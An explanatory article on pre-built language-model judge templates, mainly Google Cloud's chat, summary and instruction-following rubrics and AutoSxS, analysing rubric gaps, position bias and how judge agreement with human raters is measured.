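# Pre-built language-model judge templates for scoring chat, summaries and instruction following

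## How a judge template works and how its agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text another model has written. Google's documentation calls it an autorater. People who run a judge usually start from a judge template, a reusable prompt with criteria, a scale, and empty slots for the user's request and the response. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply templates with their cloud services, and open-source toolkits such as MLflow include their own. Developers use the scores to choose between models, or to check that a change to a chatbot or summariser has not made it worse.

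Summaries and advice have no answer key, since many different texts can be good and two good ones may share few words. The older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text. A faithful summary in fresh wording can therefore score badly, while one that copies the right phrases but drops a "not" can score well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered these measures ineffective for open-ended chat questions. Human raters can catch the missing "not", but the same paper calls human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, collected roughly 15,000 ratings from paid participants to establish how positive or how toxic 1,200 sentences were. Language-model judges are therefore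 appealing, particularly since the first large test of chat judges, in which GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

### What a template adds to a bare request

A request to grade a summary from 1 to 5 doesn't specify which qualities count, how to weigh them or how good a 3 is. A model will still return a grade, but it may apply different standards from one summary to the next.

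In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured how removing the scoring criteria and reference answer from the prompt affects a judge's agreement with people. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of nine kinds of task with hand-written criteria. With both items in the prompt, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.638 without the reference answer, 0.591 without the criteria, and 0.487 without either. Removing both had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, whose correlation fell from 0.641 to 0.346.

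Newer judges may need less guidance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried three levels of prompt detail on ten recent reasoning models. For sentiment, the detail made almost no difference, presumably because the models can already recognize it without instructions. For toxicity, where the human raters disagreed more among themselves, agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is the maximum. When the task was to mark answers right or wrong, detail hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers marked as right made up 81% of their errors with the bare prompt and 52% with the longest one. The two studies use different tasks, so they cannot show that better models have made templates less necessary. They do suggest that criteria help mainly when reasonable people could interpret the quality being judged in different ways.

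### The parts of a template

Google Cloud's documentation page *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* lists the parts of a judge template and illustrates them with a template for scoring summaries.

The *instruction* comes first, and Google supplies its text by default. It describes the judge as an expert evaluator whose job is to read the user's input, assess the response by the criteria, explain the rating step by step, and choose only ratings in the rubric. An optional *metric definition* follows. It is a sentence that names the quality being assessed, which here is the overall ability to summarise text.

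Every template must have *criteria*, which break that quality into things a judge can look for. The criteria for summaries are instruction following, groundedness, conciseness and fluency. Groundedness is defined as containing only information found in the supplied text, so a summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere fails it.

The next part, the *rating rubric*, is also compulsory and defines each score. In Google's example, a summary that is not grounded gets 1, whatever its other merits, and a grounded summary that ignores the instructions gets 2. A grounded summary that mostly follows the instructions but is neither very concise nor fluent gets 3. The descriptions of 4 and 5 differ only in the labels "good" and "very good", so the judge has little basis for choosing between them. It is also unclear which score a fluent, grounded summary should get if its only fault is that it is too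 long.

It is unclear how much such flaws matter. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the descriptions of scores 2, 3 and 4, leaving only the two ends of the scale described, the judge matched human scores at least as well. The developers of the Salamandra language models describe every level anyway, so that they know what a score means. Their *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) adds that five levels were sometimes too fine even for human experts, and that they switched to a two-point scale for some criteria. Another remedy is to write the rubric as ordered decision rules, as in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). The first rule that fits determines one of four labels, worth 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 or 0 points, so a response that fits two descriptions still gets one score.

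*Evaluation steps* are optional. They set the order of work, typically an assessment against each criterion and then a score, which makes the judge reason in writing before it gives the score. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, this reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-4o when the prompt included criteria and a reference answer (0.666 with it, 0.664 without), but it helped more when the prompt included neither (0.487 with it, 0.422 without).

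*Examples* are optional too, and Google Cloud suggests starting with five to ten. Each consists of a response, an explanation and a score. One coherence example, which scores 1, is a sentence about purple monkeys jumping onto a submarine while Beethoven's Fifth plays. Examples show the judge the output format as well as the standard. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, it gave the same verdict after two answers swapped places in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. Examples also lengthen every call, and in this test the longer prompt cost four times as much. Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

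The template ends with the *input slots*, which are placeholders in curly brackets such as `{prompt}` and `{response}`. A user can add others, such as one for a reference summary, as long as the criteria explain how to use it. Slot names vary by vendor. A template from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses `{{prompt}}` and `{{prediction}}` for the same two slots.

A template's wording affects the scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved about 30% of scores by one point, although overall agreement with human raters stayed much the same. Average scores are comparable only if they come from the same template and judge.

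### From a filled template to a score

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of an article about a bridge closure, and the response includes a repair cost that the article never mentions. A program copies the request, including the article, into the first slot and the response into the second, then sends the whole text to the judge. The judge writes a short analysis saying that the summary has two sentences and reads well, but that the repair cost isn't in the article. It then gives a rating of 1, which the rubric reserves for ungrounded summaries.

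A small piece of code called a parser then extracts the rating, which must be in a predictable place. In Yamauchi and colleagues' template, the judge writes feedback, then a fixed result marker, then a whole number. Many other templates use JSON, a text format with named fields. If a summary with a fabrication earns 1 and three good summaries earn 4, 5 and 4, the dataset average is 3.5. Four middling summaries could produce the same average, which is a reason to keep the judge's explanations. Some services rescale grades before reporting them, as AWS does with its five-point grades. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, a grade of 4 becomes 0.75 and the average of 3.5 becomes 0.625.

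Parsing a verdict rarely fails with current models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 10,000 verdicts from each of five judges and found at most four per judge that could not be parsed. Refusals were more common, with 76 from Claude Opus 5.5.

A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same filled template can yield a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Always taking the most likely output removes this variation but also loses information, because a whole number can't show that the judge's scores were split between 4 and 5, as an average of 4.4 can. When Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five sampled scores from GPT-4o, the correlation with human scores was 0.666, against 0.635 for the single most likely output. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gets the same kind of number without repeated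 sampling, by averaging the scores from 1 to 5 weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

### Pointwise and pairwise grading, fixed and adaptive rubrics

The bridge example is pointwise, meaning the judge grades one response by itself. In pairwise, or side-by-side, grading, the judge compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the template allows it. Google Cloud's pairwise templates keep the criteria of the pointwise ones but replace the five scores with "A", "SAME" and "B". The judge puts its verdict in one output field and its reasoning in another. The pairwise result for a dataset is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response is judged better, often with a tie counted as half a win.

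Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between pointwise and pairwise grading. Pointwise scores may miss a slight difference between two good answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Pairwise grading is harder to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For example, 9 models make 36 pairs, and 20 make 190. Pairwise grading is also prone to position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. The usual precaution is to run every comparison a second time with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the cost.

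All the rubrics so far are fixed, so they are the same for every request. An adaptive rubric is a list of pass-or-fail criteria that a model generates for each request, and the score is the passing rate, the share of criteria that the response meets. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* recommends starting with metrics that use adaptive rubrics.

### Measuring agreement on single items

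Whatever the format, a judge's output is only useful as a stand-in for human ratings if it resembles them. The simplest measure of resemblance is raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same answer. Take 100 pairs of responses, each with one verdict from a judge and one from a person:

| | Human chooses A | Human chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
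| Judge chooses B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. But a judge that always answered "A" without reading anything would also score 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rates of choosing A and B:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

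Here both raters choose A 80% of the time. By chance they would both choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both choose B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that always answers "A" would get.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. In the example, the raters disagree on 20% of pairs, where chance would produce 32%, so 62.5% of the expected disagreement remains. They also recommend looking at each category separately. Of all the A verdicts given by the judge and the human, 87.5% matched the other rater's verdict, compared with only 50% of the B verdicts. If A is the current model and B a candidate replacement,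 the judge and the human agree less often on cases where the replacement wins.

A popular set of labels calls kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses these labels but calls them arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how evenly the verdicts are split between A and B. If the judge and human had both chosen A in 40 pairs and B in 40, with the same 20 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60, so it is best to report both raw agreement and kappa.

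Plain kappa compares two raters and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, with missing data, and on ordered scales. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the formula as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the 100 pairs above, alpha is 0.378, practically the same as kappa. The two can differ more on a scale such as 1 to 5, where the ordinal version of alpha treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and alpha was higher than an unweighted kappa because many of their disagreements were between neighbouring scores. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, and one between 0.67 and 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions.

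Many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders match. Both ignore a constant shift, as *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* (Yandi, 2026) points out. If people score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 although the two never agree on a score. The shift doesn't change which response ranks higher, but it misleads someone who releases a product when its average score passes 4. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between human raters.

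### Agreement on the ranking of systems

Developers often care less about single verdicts than about which of several models is best. To test a judge on this, they can rank the models by the judge's scores and by human scores, then compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

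A judge can match people on most individual comparisons and still rank the models differently, or match them less often and rank the models the same way. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons. A judge that gets 30% of verdicts wrong at random will still put X ahead, with 54%. A second judge is biased toward Y's style and picks Y in one in five of the comparisons where people preferred X. It disagrees with people in only 12% of all comparisons, but it gives X 48% and so reverses the ranking. Averaging over many items reduces random error but not systematic bias.

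Han and Kim found both patterns in real data. Their five judges reassessed 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between replies from two anonymous models. Every judge had low agreement with the voters on individual comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.22. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of only 0.30, ranked the nine models almost as the voters did. Its tau was 0.89, meaning that two of the 36 model pairs were in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs in the wrong order. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking. The voters must account for some of the low agreement, since each comparison has only one user's vote. The spread in tau is harder to attribute to them, so nobody can assume that a noisy judge will rank models correctly without checking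 that judge.

Bias is clearer in search. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), language-model judges placed every ranking system built on a language model above the "oracle" systems that human assessors ranked highest.

### Why human agreement is the yardstick

What counts as a good kappa or alpha depends on the task, because people disagree more on some tasks than on others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. Alpha among the human raters was 0.75 for whether a code summary was adequate and 0.23 for whether code was readable. An alpha of 0.5 between judge and human would be disappointing for the first task and surprisingly high for the second. A judge's agreement with a human is therefore naturally compared with that between two humans on the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge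 agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

Researchers often score a judge against the mean or median of several human ratings. A pooled rating is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to match. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), for example, compares its judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the correlations between individual experts, which favours the judge. He and colleagues make the test fairer by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judge from each of the three original studies fell short of the human baseline overall.

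*Beyond correlation* (2024) argued that a single figure can also hide where the disagreement lies. In the commit messages that He and colleagues studied (programmers' notes on what they changed), human ratings spread over two or more points on nearly half the items. On disputed items like these, a judge can look better than the human raters, partly because of how the items were selected. The researchers picked them because those raters disagreed, which lowers the human score but not the judge's. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage when rating adequacy.

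A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people gave the ratings. Narayanan compared one judge's scores with two panels' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A figure for "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless readers know which panel it refers to.

Checking judges against each other costs less than collecting human ratings, but it doesn't show whether the judges agree with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human ratings made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Checks against human judgment are still rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

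## Google's fixed templates for chat, summaries and instruction following

Google Cloud publishes 22 fixed judge templates, one pointwise and one pairwise for each of 11 uses. Some cover a single quality, such as fluency, while others combine several into one score. The three pairs in this section grade chat replies, summaries, and how well a response follows instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service API*, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge for most of the service's model-based metrics.

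Google now steers users towards adaptive rubrics, but the fixed templates still work. Its newer programming library supports the pointwise templates. Pairwise grading requires the older evaluation module, which Google Cloud maintains for existing workflows but no longer actively develops.

### Chat

The chat template has slots for the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the model's reply to it. The judge reads the whole conversation but grades only that reply. To grade every reply in a ten-turn conversation, a developer would have to run the template ten times, with a longer history each time, and then decide how to combine the scores.

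The judge assesses the reply on seven criteria, but only five of them appear in the rating rubric:

| Criterion | What the judge looks for | In the rating rubric? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Organised ideas with clear transitions | No |
| Fluency | Natural, grammatical language | No |
| Instruction following | Every requirement of the request met | Yes |
| Groundedness | Only information from the context | Yes |
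| Verbosity | Enough detail, without being too long or too short | Yes |
| Collaborativity | Follow-up questions, suggestions or insights where they fit | Yes |
| Recall | Understanding and use of earlier turns | Yes |

The judge reviews the conversation history, assesses the reply on each criterion, then chooses a score from 1 to 5 and gives a short rationale. A 5 is for a reply that is "exceptionally collaborative", shows excellent recall of the conversation, has the right length, follows instructions closely and is fully grounded. A 3 means all of these qualities are middling, and a 1 means they are all poor. The rubric works well when a reply is about equally good on every criterion, but it gives little guidance for scoring a reply that follows every instruction but shows poor recall of the conversation.

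A bigger gap is that the score descriptions don't mention coherence or fluency, which the judge assesses in the second step. Read literally, the rubric could still give a rambling reply a 5. Most judges would probably lower the score, since Google asks for a rationale that considers every criterion, but the rubric leaves the size of the deduction to each judge.

The groundedness criterion is also a poor fit for open conversation. Suppose a user asks what time it is in Lagos when it is noon in Tokyo. The correct reply, 4 a.m., appears nowhere in the conversation, and the criterion bars outside information. Google's question-answering template softens the same criterion with the words "if the context is present", but the chat template has no such exception. The criterion can also favor repeating a mistake over correcting it. If the chatbot invented a train time three turns ago, that time is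 now part of the context, so repeating it counts as grounded, while correcting it requires outside information. A capable judge probably accepts common knowledge anyway, but the template doesn't define how much is allowed, so two judge models may apply different limits.

The Lagos reply has a second problem. The criterion for collaborativity calls for follow-up questions or suggestions only "when appropriate", but the description of a score of 5 omits that condition. A judge that follows the rubric may therefore prefer a chatbot that adds an unnecessary question about the user's travel plans.

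In the pairwise version, the judge receives the same history with two replies, analyses each reply on all seven criteria, compares them and answers "A", "SAME" or "B". To win, a reply must be "significantly better" across multiple criteria. "SAME" is for replies with no significant differences. If two dinner suggestions are equally good except that one fails to account for a peanut allergy the user mentioned earlier, neither description fits, because the failure is serious but mainly one of recall. Small advantages should all end up as ties, so the template is poorly suited to comparing two versions of the same model. As printed, it also contains a stray code comment that labels the second reply as the candidate model's, so copying the text unchanged shows the judge which reply comes from the model under test.

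### Summaries

The summary template has only two slots, one for the user's request and the source text and one for the summary. In the metric definition, Google adds that the judge should pay special attention to word or sentence limits and that the summary should be shorter than the source.

The summarization template's four criteria are instruction following, groundedness, conciseness and fluency. Coverage of the main points, which many people would put first, appears only under conciseness, which requires the summary to avoid "a significant loss in key information". By that definition, a summary that says only that an article is about buses isn't concise, but a judge that uses the ordinary meaning of the word could easily miss the fault. The question-answering template has a separate criterion for completeness.

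The judge first assesses the summary and then scores it. For the first step, Google lists instruction following, groundedness, conciseness and "verbosity", although the criteria include fluency instead of verbosity.

The rating rubric ranks faults more than it measures quality. It has four criteria: groundedness, instruction following, conciseness and fluency. If each is either met or not met, there are 16 possible combinations. The eight with an ungrounded summary get 1, and the four with a grounded summary that ignores the instructions get 2. In the remaining four, a summary that meets every criterion fits both 4 and 5, and one that is neither concise nor fluent fits 3. The rubric has no score for a summary that fails only on conciseness or only on fluency.

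The ranking oddly places a refusal to summarise above an excellent summary with one invented date. The refusal gets a 2 because it adds no outside information but doesn't follow the instructions, while the summary gets a 1 because the invented date counts as outside information.

A concrete case shows how much the judge has to fill in. Google's documentation includes a sample request to summarise a short text in one sentence. The text is about a major city that plans to overhaul its public transport to ease congestion and reduce its carbon footprint, and whose officials expect better access for residents and visitors. Here are three made-up summaries of it:

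| Summary | Fault | Score under the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "A major city plans to overhaul its public transport to cut congestion and emissions. Officials expect it to become easier to use." | Two sentences | 2, possibly 3 |
| "A major city plans to spend $2 billion overhauling its public transport to cut congestion and emissions." | Invented cost | 1 |
| "Overhaul of public transport is what a major city has plans of, congestion and emissions for reducing." | Clumsy | None fits; 3 or 4 |

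The second summary is the simplest to score. Like the bridge summary with the invented repair cost, it gets 1.

The first summary breaks the only explicit limit in the request, and the metric definition emphasizes such limits, so 2 is the natural score. But a judge might decide that a faithful summary with one sentence too many "mostly follows" the instructions, which is the wording used for a 3. A 3 also requires the summary to be neither very concise nor fluent, and this summary is very concise and fluent.

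No score exactly fits the clumsy summary. It is grounded, short and a single sentence, which rules out 1 and 2, but it isn't fluent, which rules out 4 and 5. The description of a 3 fits the bad prose but not the length. A judge will probably give it a 3 as the nearest match, though another could reasonably give it a 4 because it has only one fault. Either way, the clumsy summary gets the highest score. That may suit a news service that can fix the grammar but not the facts, while a company that sends summaries straight to customers might rank them differently.

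The pairwise template has the same criteria but does not rank faults. The judge decides which response summarises the text better "as per the criteria". Of the first two summaries, a judge can choose the one with the invented cost because it keeps to one sentence, even though the pointwise rubric places it lower. A developer who switches from pointwise to pairwise grading may therefore change which faults count most.

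Google's sample code grades two summaries and reports a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.12, so one summary must have scored 5 and the other 2. A 2 means that a summary doesn't follow its instructions, yet both seem to follow theirs. One was supposed to cover the transport plan in a single sentence, and the other was supposed to explain an archaeological find to a five-year-old, and each does so. The printed output doesn't show which summary got the 2 or why.

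### Instruction following

The instruction-following template has the same two slots, for the user's prompt and the response. It has only one criterion, which is whether the response shows a clear understanding of the instructions and satisfies all of their requirements. The five scores describe how far it does so:

- **5, complete fulfilment:** the response addresses every aspect and requirement, and the user would feel completely understood.
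- **4, good fulfilment:** it addresses most of them, with very minor omissions or slight deviations.
- **3, some fulfilment:** it leaves out some minor aspects, ignores some requirements, or both. The user would feel partially understood.
- **2, poor fulfilment:** it addresses part of the instruction but misses key requirements or major components.
- **1, no fulfilment:** it misses the most important aspects, and the user would feel that the request was not understood at all.

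The evaluation steps cover the user's intent and explicit requirements separately. The judge first assesses whether the user would feel ignored or misinterpreted, then whether the response follows any instructions on length, tone, format or content.

The descriptions are fuller than those for summaries, and no two are the same. The hard part is deciding how important each requirement is. There is only a fine distinction between missing "very minor details", which allows a 4, and missing "minor aspects", which means a 3. A response that ignores requirements also gets a 3, but one that misses key requirements gets a 2. The two-sentence summary from the example could therefore get a 4 if the judge sees the extra sentence as a slight deviation, a 3 if it sees an ignored requirement, or a 2 if it considers the length limit essential.

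The other two summaries should both get 5, or close to it. Neither a false cost nor clumsy prose breaks the instruction to summarise the text in one sentence, unless the judge counts accuracy as an implied part of every request for a summary. So the summary with the invented cost can get the lowest score from one template and the highest from another. Developers who care about both facts and instructions need both templates, or at least need to know which one produced a score.

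The pairwise version defines the better response as the one that follows "all or more requirements", which puts more weight on how many requirements a response meets. Suppose someone asks for three vegetarian dinners in a table, without nuts. Response A meets three of the four requirements, but one dish contains cashews. Response B meets two, because it avoids meat and nuts but offers only two dinners, in a plain list. A judge that counts the requirements met will choose A. On the pointwise scale, a judge that treats the ban on nuts as a key requirement would give A a 2 and might give B a 3.

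Code can check some requirements without a judge. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* describes custom Python functions that the service can run on every response. A few lines of code could count the sentences in a summary, leaving the judge the parts of the instruction that need interpretation.

### Grading several qualities in one call

The chat judge assesses seven qualities in one call and returns a single score. People who grade this way are prone to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this effect, and related effects in language-model judges, as the reason its judges score one criterion at a time.

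The best direct comparison comes from a different task, simulated safety audits, in which one model plays out a scenario to see whether another will misbehave. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how openly the audited model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. The standard judge for these audits scores forty dimensions in one call, so they built a second version that scores one dimension per call, using the same rubric text for that dimension. One of the researchers then rated 65 transcripts by hand on a scale from 1 to 10.

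With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, scoring one dimension at a time instead of all forty at once raised the Spearman correlation with the human labels from 0.763 to 0.815 and cut the average error from 1.97 points to 1.60. Scores from the forty-dimension version were also about one point too low on average, which Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute to diluted attention. The choice of judge model mattered much more than the number of dimensions. GPT-5.4, an older model, reached a correlation of only 0.247 when scoring one dimension at a time, up from 0.162 when scoring all forty.

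This is modest evidence for splitting up the chat template. The sample is small, and the annotator could see the judges' anonymised verdicts while rating, which may have pulled the labels towards them. Going from seven criteria to one is also a smaller change than going from forty to one. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the single large call for their measure of overall concerning behaviour, because that score summarises the other dimensions. A score for overall chat quality is a similar summary.

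Halo may be no worse in language models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judges with trained human raters on two sets of student essays. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between scores for different traits after a statistical model had accounted for the scores it expected. On the first set, the correlation was 0.19 for the median judge, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Replacing a human panel with a judge would not necessarily add a halo problem, though these results are for essays, not chat.

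Developers can score some criteria separately with Google's other templates. Coherence, fluency, instruction following, groundedness and verbosity each have their own template, but collaborativity and recall do not. These templates have no slot for the conversation history, so a developer would have to put the whole conversation into the prompt slot.

Their scales also differ. The groundedness template returns 0 or 1, so any unsupported detail fails the whole response. In a summary, the same detail leads to a 1 out of 5, while the chat rubric allows "minor ungrounded information" in a reply that gets a 3. Verbosity runs from −2 for too short to 2 for too long, with 0 as the ideal. A model that writes half its replies far too long and half far too short would average 0, so the spread of verbosity scores or their average distance from 0 is more useful than the plain average.

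### Swapping the order and repeating the call

In all the pairwise templates, Response A comes from the baseline model and Response B from the candidate. If a judge tends to favour one position, as chat judges often do, the bias always helps the same model, and more data won't remove it.

Google Cloud's *Configure a judge model* describes a remedy called "response flipping", in which the two responses trade places in half of the calls. The guide presents flipping as an option to enable, but *AutoraterConfig*, the technical reference for the same settings, lists it as on by default. According to the reference, the user must also name the two data fields that hold the responses. Google's sample code for comparing summaries doesn't name them, so it is safer to set both the flipping option and the field names explicitly.

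The same settings control how many times the service calls the judge for each item, from 1 to 32, with a default of 4. With flipping on, the default gives two calls in each order. If a judge always chooses the first response, the four calls produce two votes for each model. The guide doesn't explain whether the service records such a split as a tie. A developer could run each order separately and count the conflicts.

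Repeated ratings also help with pointwise scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from several judges, with some randomness in the output. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response, and two responses often received equal ratings. Averaging several ratings helps with both problems.

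Grading 500 chat replies with four samples each takes 2,000 calls, and grading them on seven criteria in separate calls would take 14,000. Repeated sampling also doesn't fix a vague rubric. Four calls on the clumsy summary might produce three 3s and a 4. That variation is a useful sign of the judge's uncertainty, but the average of 3.25 doesn't establish what score the summary deserves.

### Adding criteria and examples

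Google expects users to adapt the templates. It advises them to identify missing criteria, define them clearly, and rewrite the rating rubric to include the new criteria and their relative importance. Users can also rank the criteria in the evaluation steps.

Google's example adds "reference alignment" to the summary template, so the judge also compares the summary with a reference summary. This addition separates the top two scores, because a summary that meets all the original criteria gets 5 if it matches the reference and 4 if it doesn't.

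The lower part of the rubric gets worse, however. A 3 now goes to a summary that is not very concise, not fluent and not aligned with the reference. With each criterion again counted as met or not met, five of the 32 combinations have no score, up from two in the original. These still include the clumsy summary if it matches the reference, since its only fault is poor prose.

When there is no reference, a simpler edit closes every gap in the original. A grounded summary that follows the instructions could get 5 if it is concise and fluent, 4 if it fails on one of these, and 3 if it fails on both. The clumsy summary would then get a 4. The judge would no longer have to invent a rule, and anyone who finds that score too generous could change the rule. Coverage of the main points also deserves its own criterion, though each added criterion means checking the combinations again.

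Google recommends choosing example responses similar to the data the judge will grade and placing them before the text to be graded. Its three examples for coherence have scores of 1, 3 and 5. The example that scores 3 is a short text on children and language learning whose two points are relevant but poorly connected. It is more instructive than the one that scores 1, a random sentence that hardly any judge would get wrong. For summaries, the clumsy summary and the two-sentence summary would make good examples, because the rubric doesn't settle how to score them.

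Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* suggests pairwise grading when it is hard to describe what each score means. Pairwise grading needs three descriptions rather than five, but those can also be flawed, as the "significantly better" wording in the chat template shows.

The same guide states that Google's judge models are "calibrated with human raters", but it gives no agreement figures for the templates. General calibration also wouldn't show how a judge handles a particular template on a particular company's data. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* explains how developers can check this by adding a column of human ratings to their dataset, which the service compares with the judge's scores. The service reports balanced accuracy, which is the share of items in each human-assigned category that the judge put in the same category, averaged across categories. It also reports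 a balanced F1 score, which takes into account the items the judge wrongly put in each category, and a table showing which scores the judge gave in place of the human ones.

Like plain kappa, both accuracy figures count all disagreements equally. This distorts the results for the unedited summary template, because a person and a judge who agree completely about a good summary can still give it different scores. Merging scores of 4 and 5 before the comparison removes that source of disagreement.

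## AutoSxS, Google's side-by-side comparison of two models

AutoSxS (automatic side-by-side) is a Google Cloud tool that gives two models the same requests and has a judge pick the better response to each. Google sets the criteria and the judge's instructions, and the developer supplies the data, whereas developers who use Google's pairwise templates can rewrite the judge's prompt.

*LLM Comparator* (2024) draws on conversations with more than 20 people at a large technology company, where automatic side-by-side comparison was one of the most common ways to evaluate a language model. After training a new model, developers compared it with the deployed one on a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, and only then paid for slower human evaluation.

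### From dataset to win rate

Google Cloud's source code for `autosxs_pipeline` (2023) divides the work into three stages: collecting the responses, judging them and calculating the win rates.

The developer starts with a table in which each row is one example. Some columns identify the row, and others hold the material for the prompt, such as an article to summarise. The table can also include responses from one or both models. If a model's responses are missing, AutoSxS inserts the row's material into a prompt and runs the model. According to Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation*, this works only for models in Google's registry that can process requests in batches. For any other model, the developer must supply the responses.

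In the second stage, the judge receives Google's fixed instruction, the developer's description of the task, any context and the two responses. It gets only one task description, even if the two models had different prompts. In one of Google's sample requests, model A is prompted to answer "from the point of view of a college professor", but the judge's task description leaves this out. The judge therefore has no reason to reward model A for sounding like a professor, and may mark it down for doing so.

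For each row, the judge returns a choice, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an explanation. AutoSxS then reports how often each model won. Developers who repeat a comparison over several months should use a fixed version of the task, such as `summarization@001`. With the latest version, a change in the win rate might come from a new judge.

### Two tasks and four criteria

AutoSxS handles only summarisation and question answering. It has no chat task, and instruction following appears only as one of the criteria for summaries. Each task limits input to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), or about 3,000 English words, which is enough for most news articles but not for a long report.

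The judge compares summaries on four criteria:

- **Follows instructions:** how well the response shows an understanding of the instruction.
- **Grounded:** whether it contains only information from the instruction and context.
- **Comprehensive:** how well it captures the key details.
- **Brief:** whether it is verbose, flowery or too terse.

For summaries, AutoSxS has a separate criterion for coverage of the main points, which Google's fixed template lacks, but it has none for fluency. The clumsy summary of the transport plan ("Overhaul of public transport is what a major city has plans of...") breaks none of the four criteria. Taken literally, the criteria rank it above both the summary with an extra sentence and the one with an invented cost. A capable judge might still penalise the bad grammar, but the developer can't add a criterion to make sure. Google also doesn't state which criterion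 matters most, so the judge has to decide whether an invented cost is worse than an extra sentence.

### Choosing without a tie

The judge's choice can be "Model A", "Model B" or "Error", which means that something prevented the judge from reaching a verdict. Google's pairwise templates offer "SAME" for two equally good responses, but AutoSxS has no such option.

Suppose a new model writes better summaries of 20 articles out of 100 and equally good summaries of the other 80. If the judge chooses at random between equals, the new model should win about 20 + 40 = 60 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win would also give 60%, but the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points instead of nearly 10. The forced choice also hides how often the summaries are equally good, since a model that is better on 60 articles and worse on 40 would get the same win rate.

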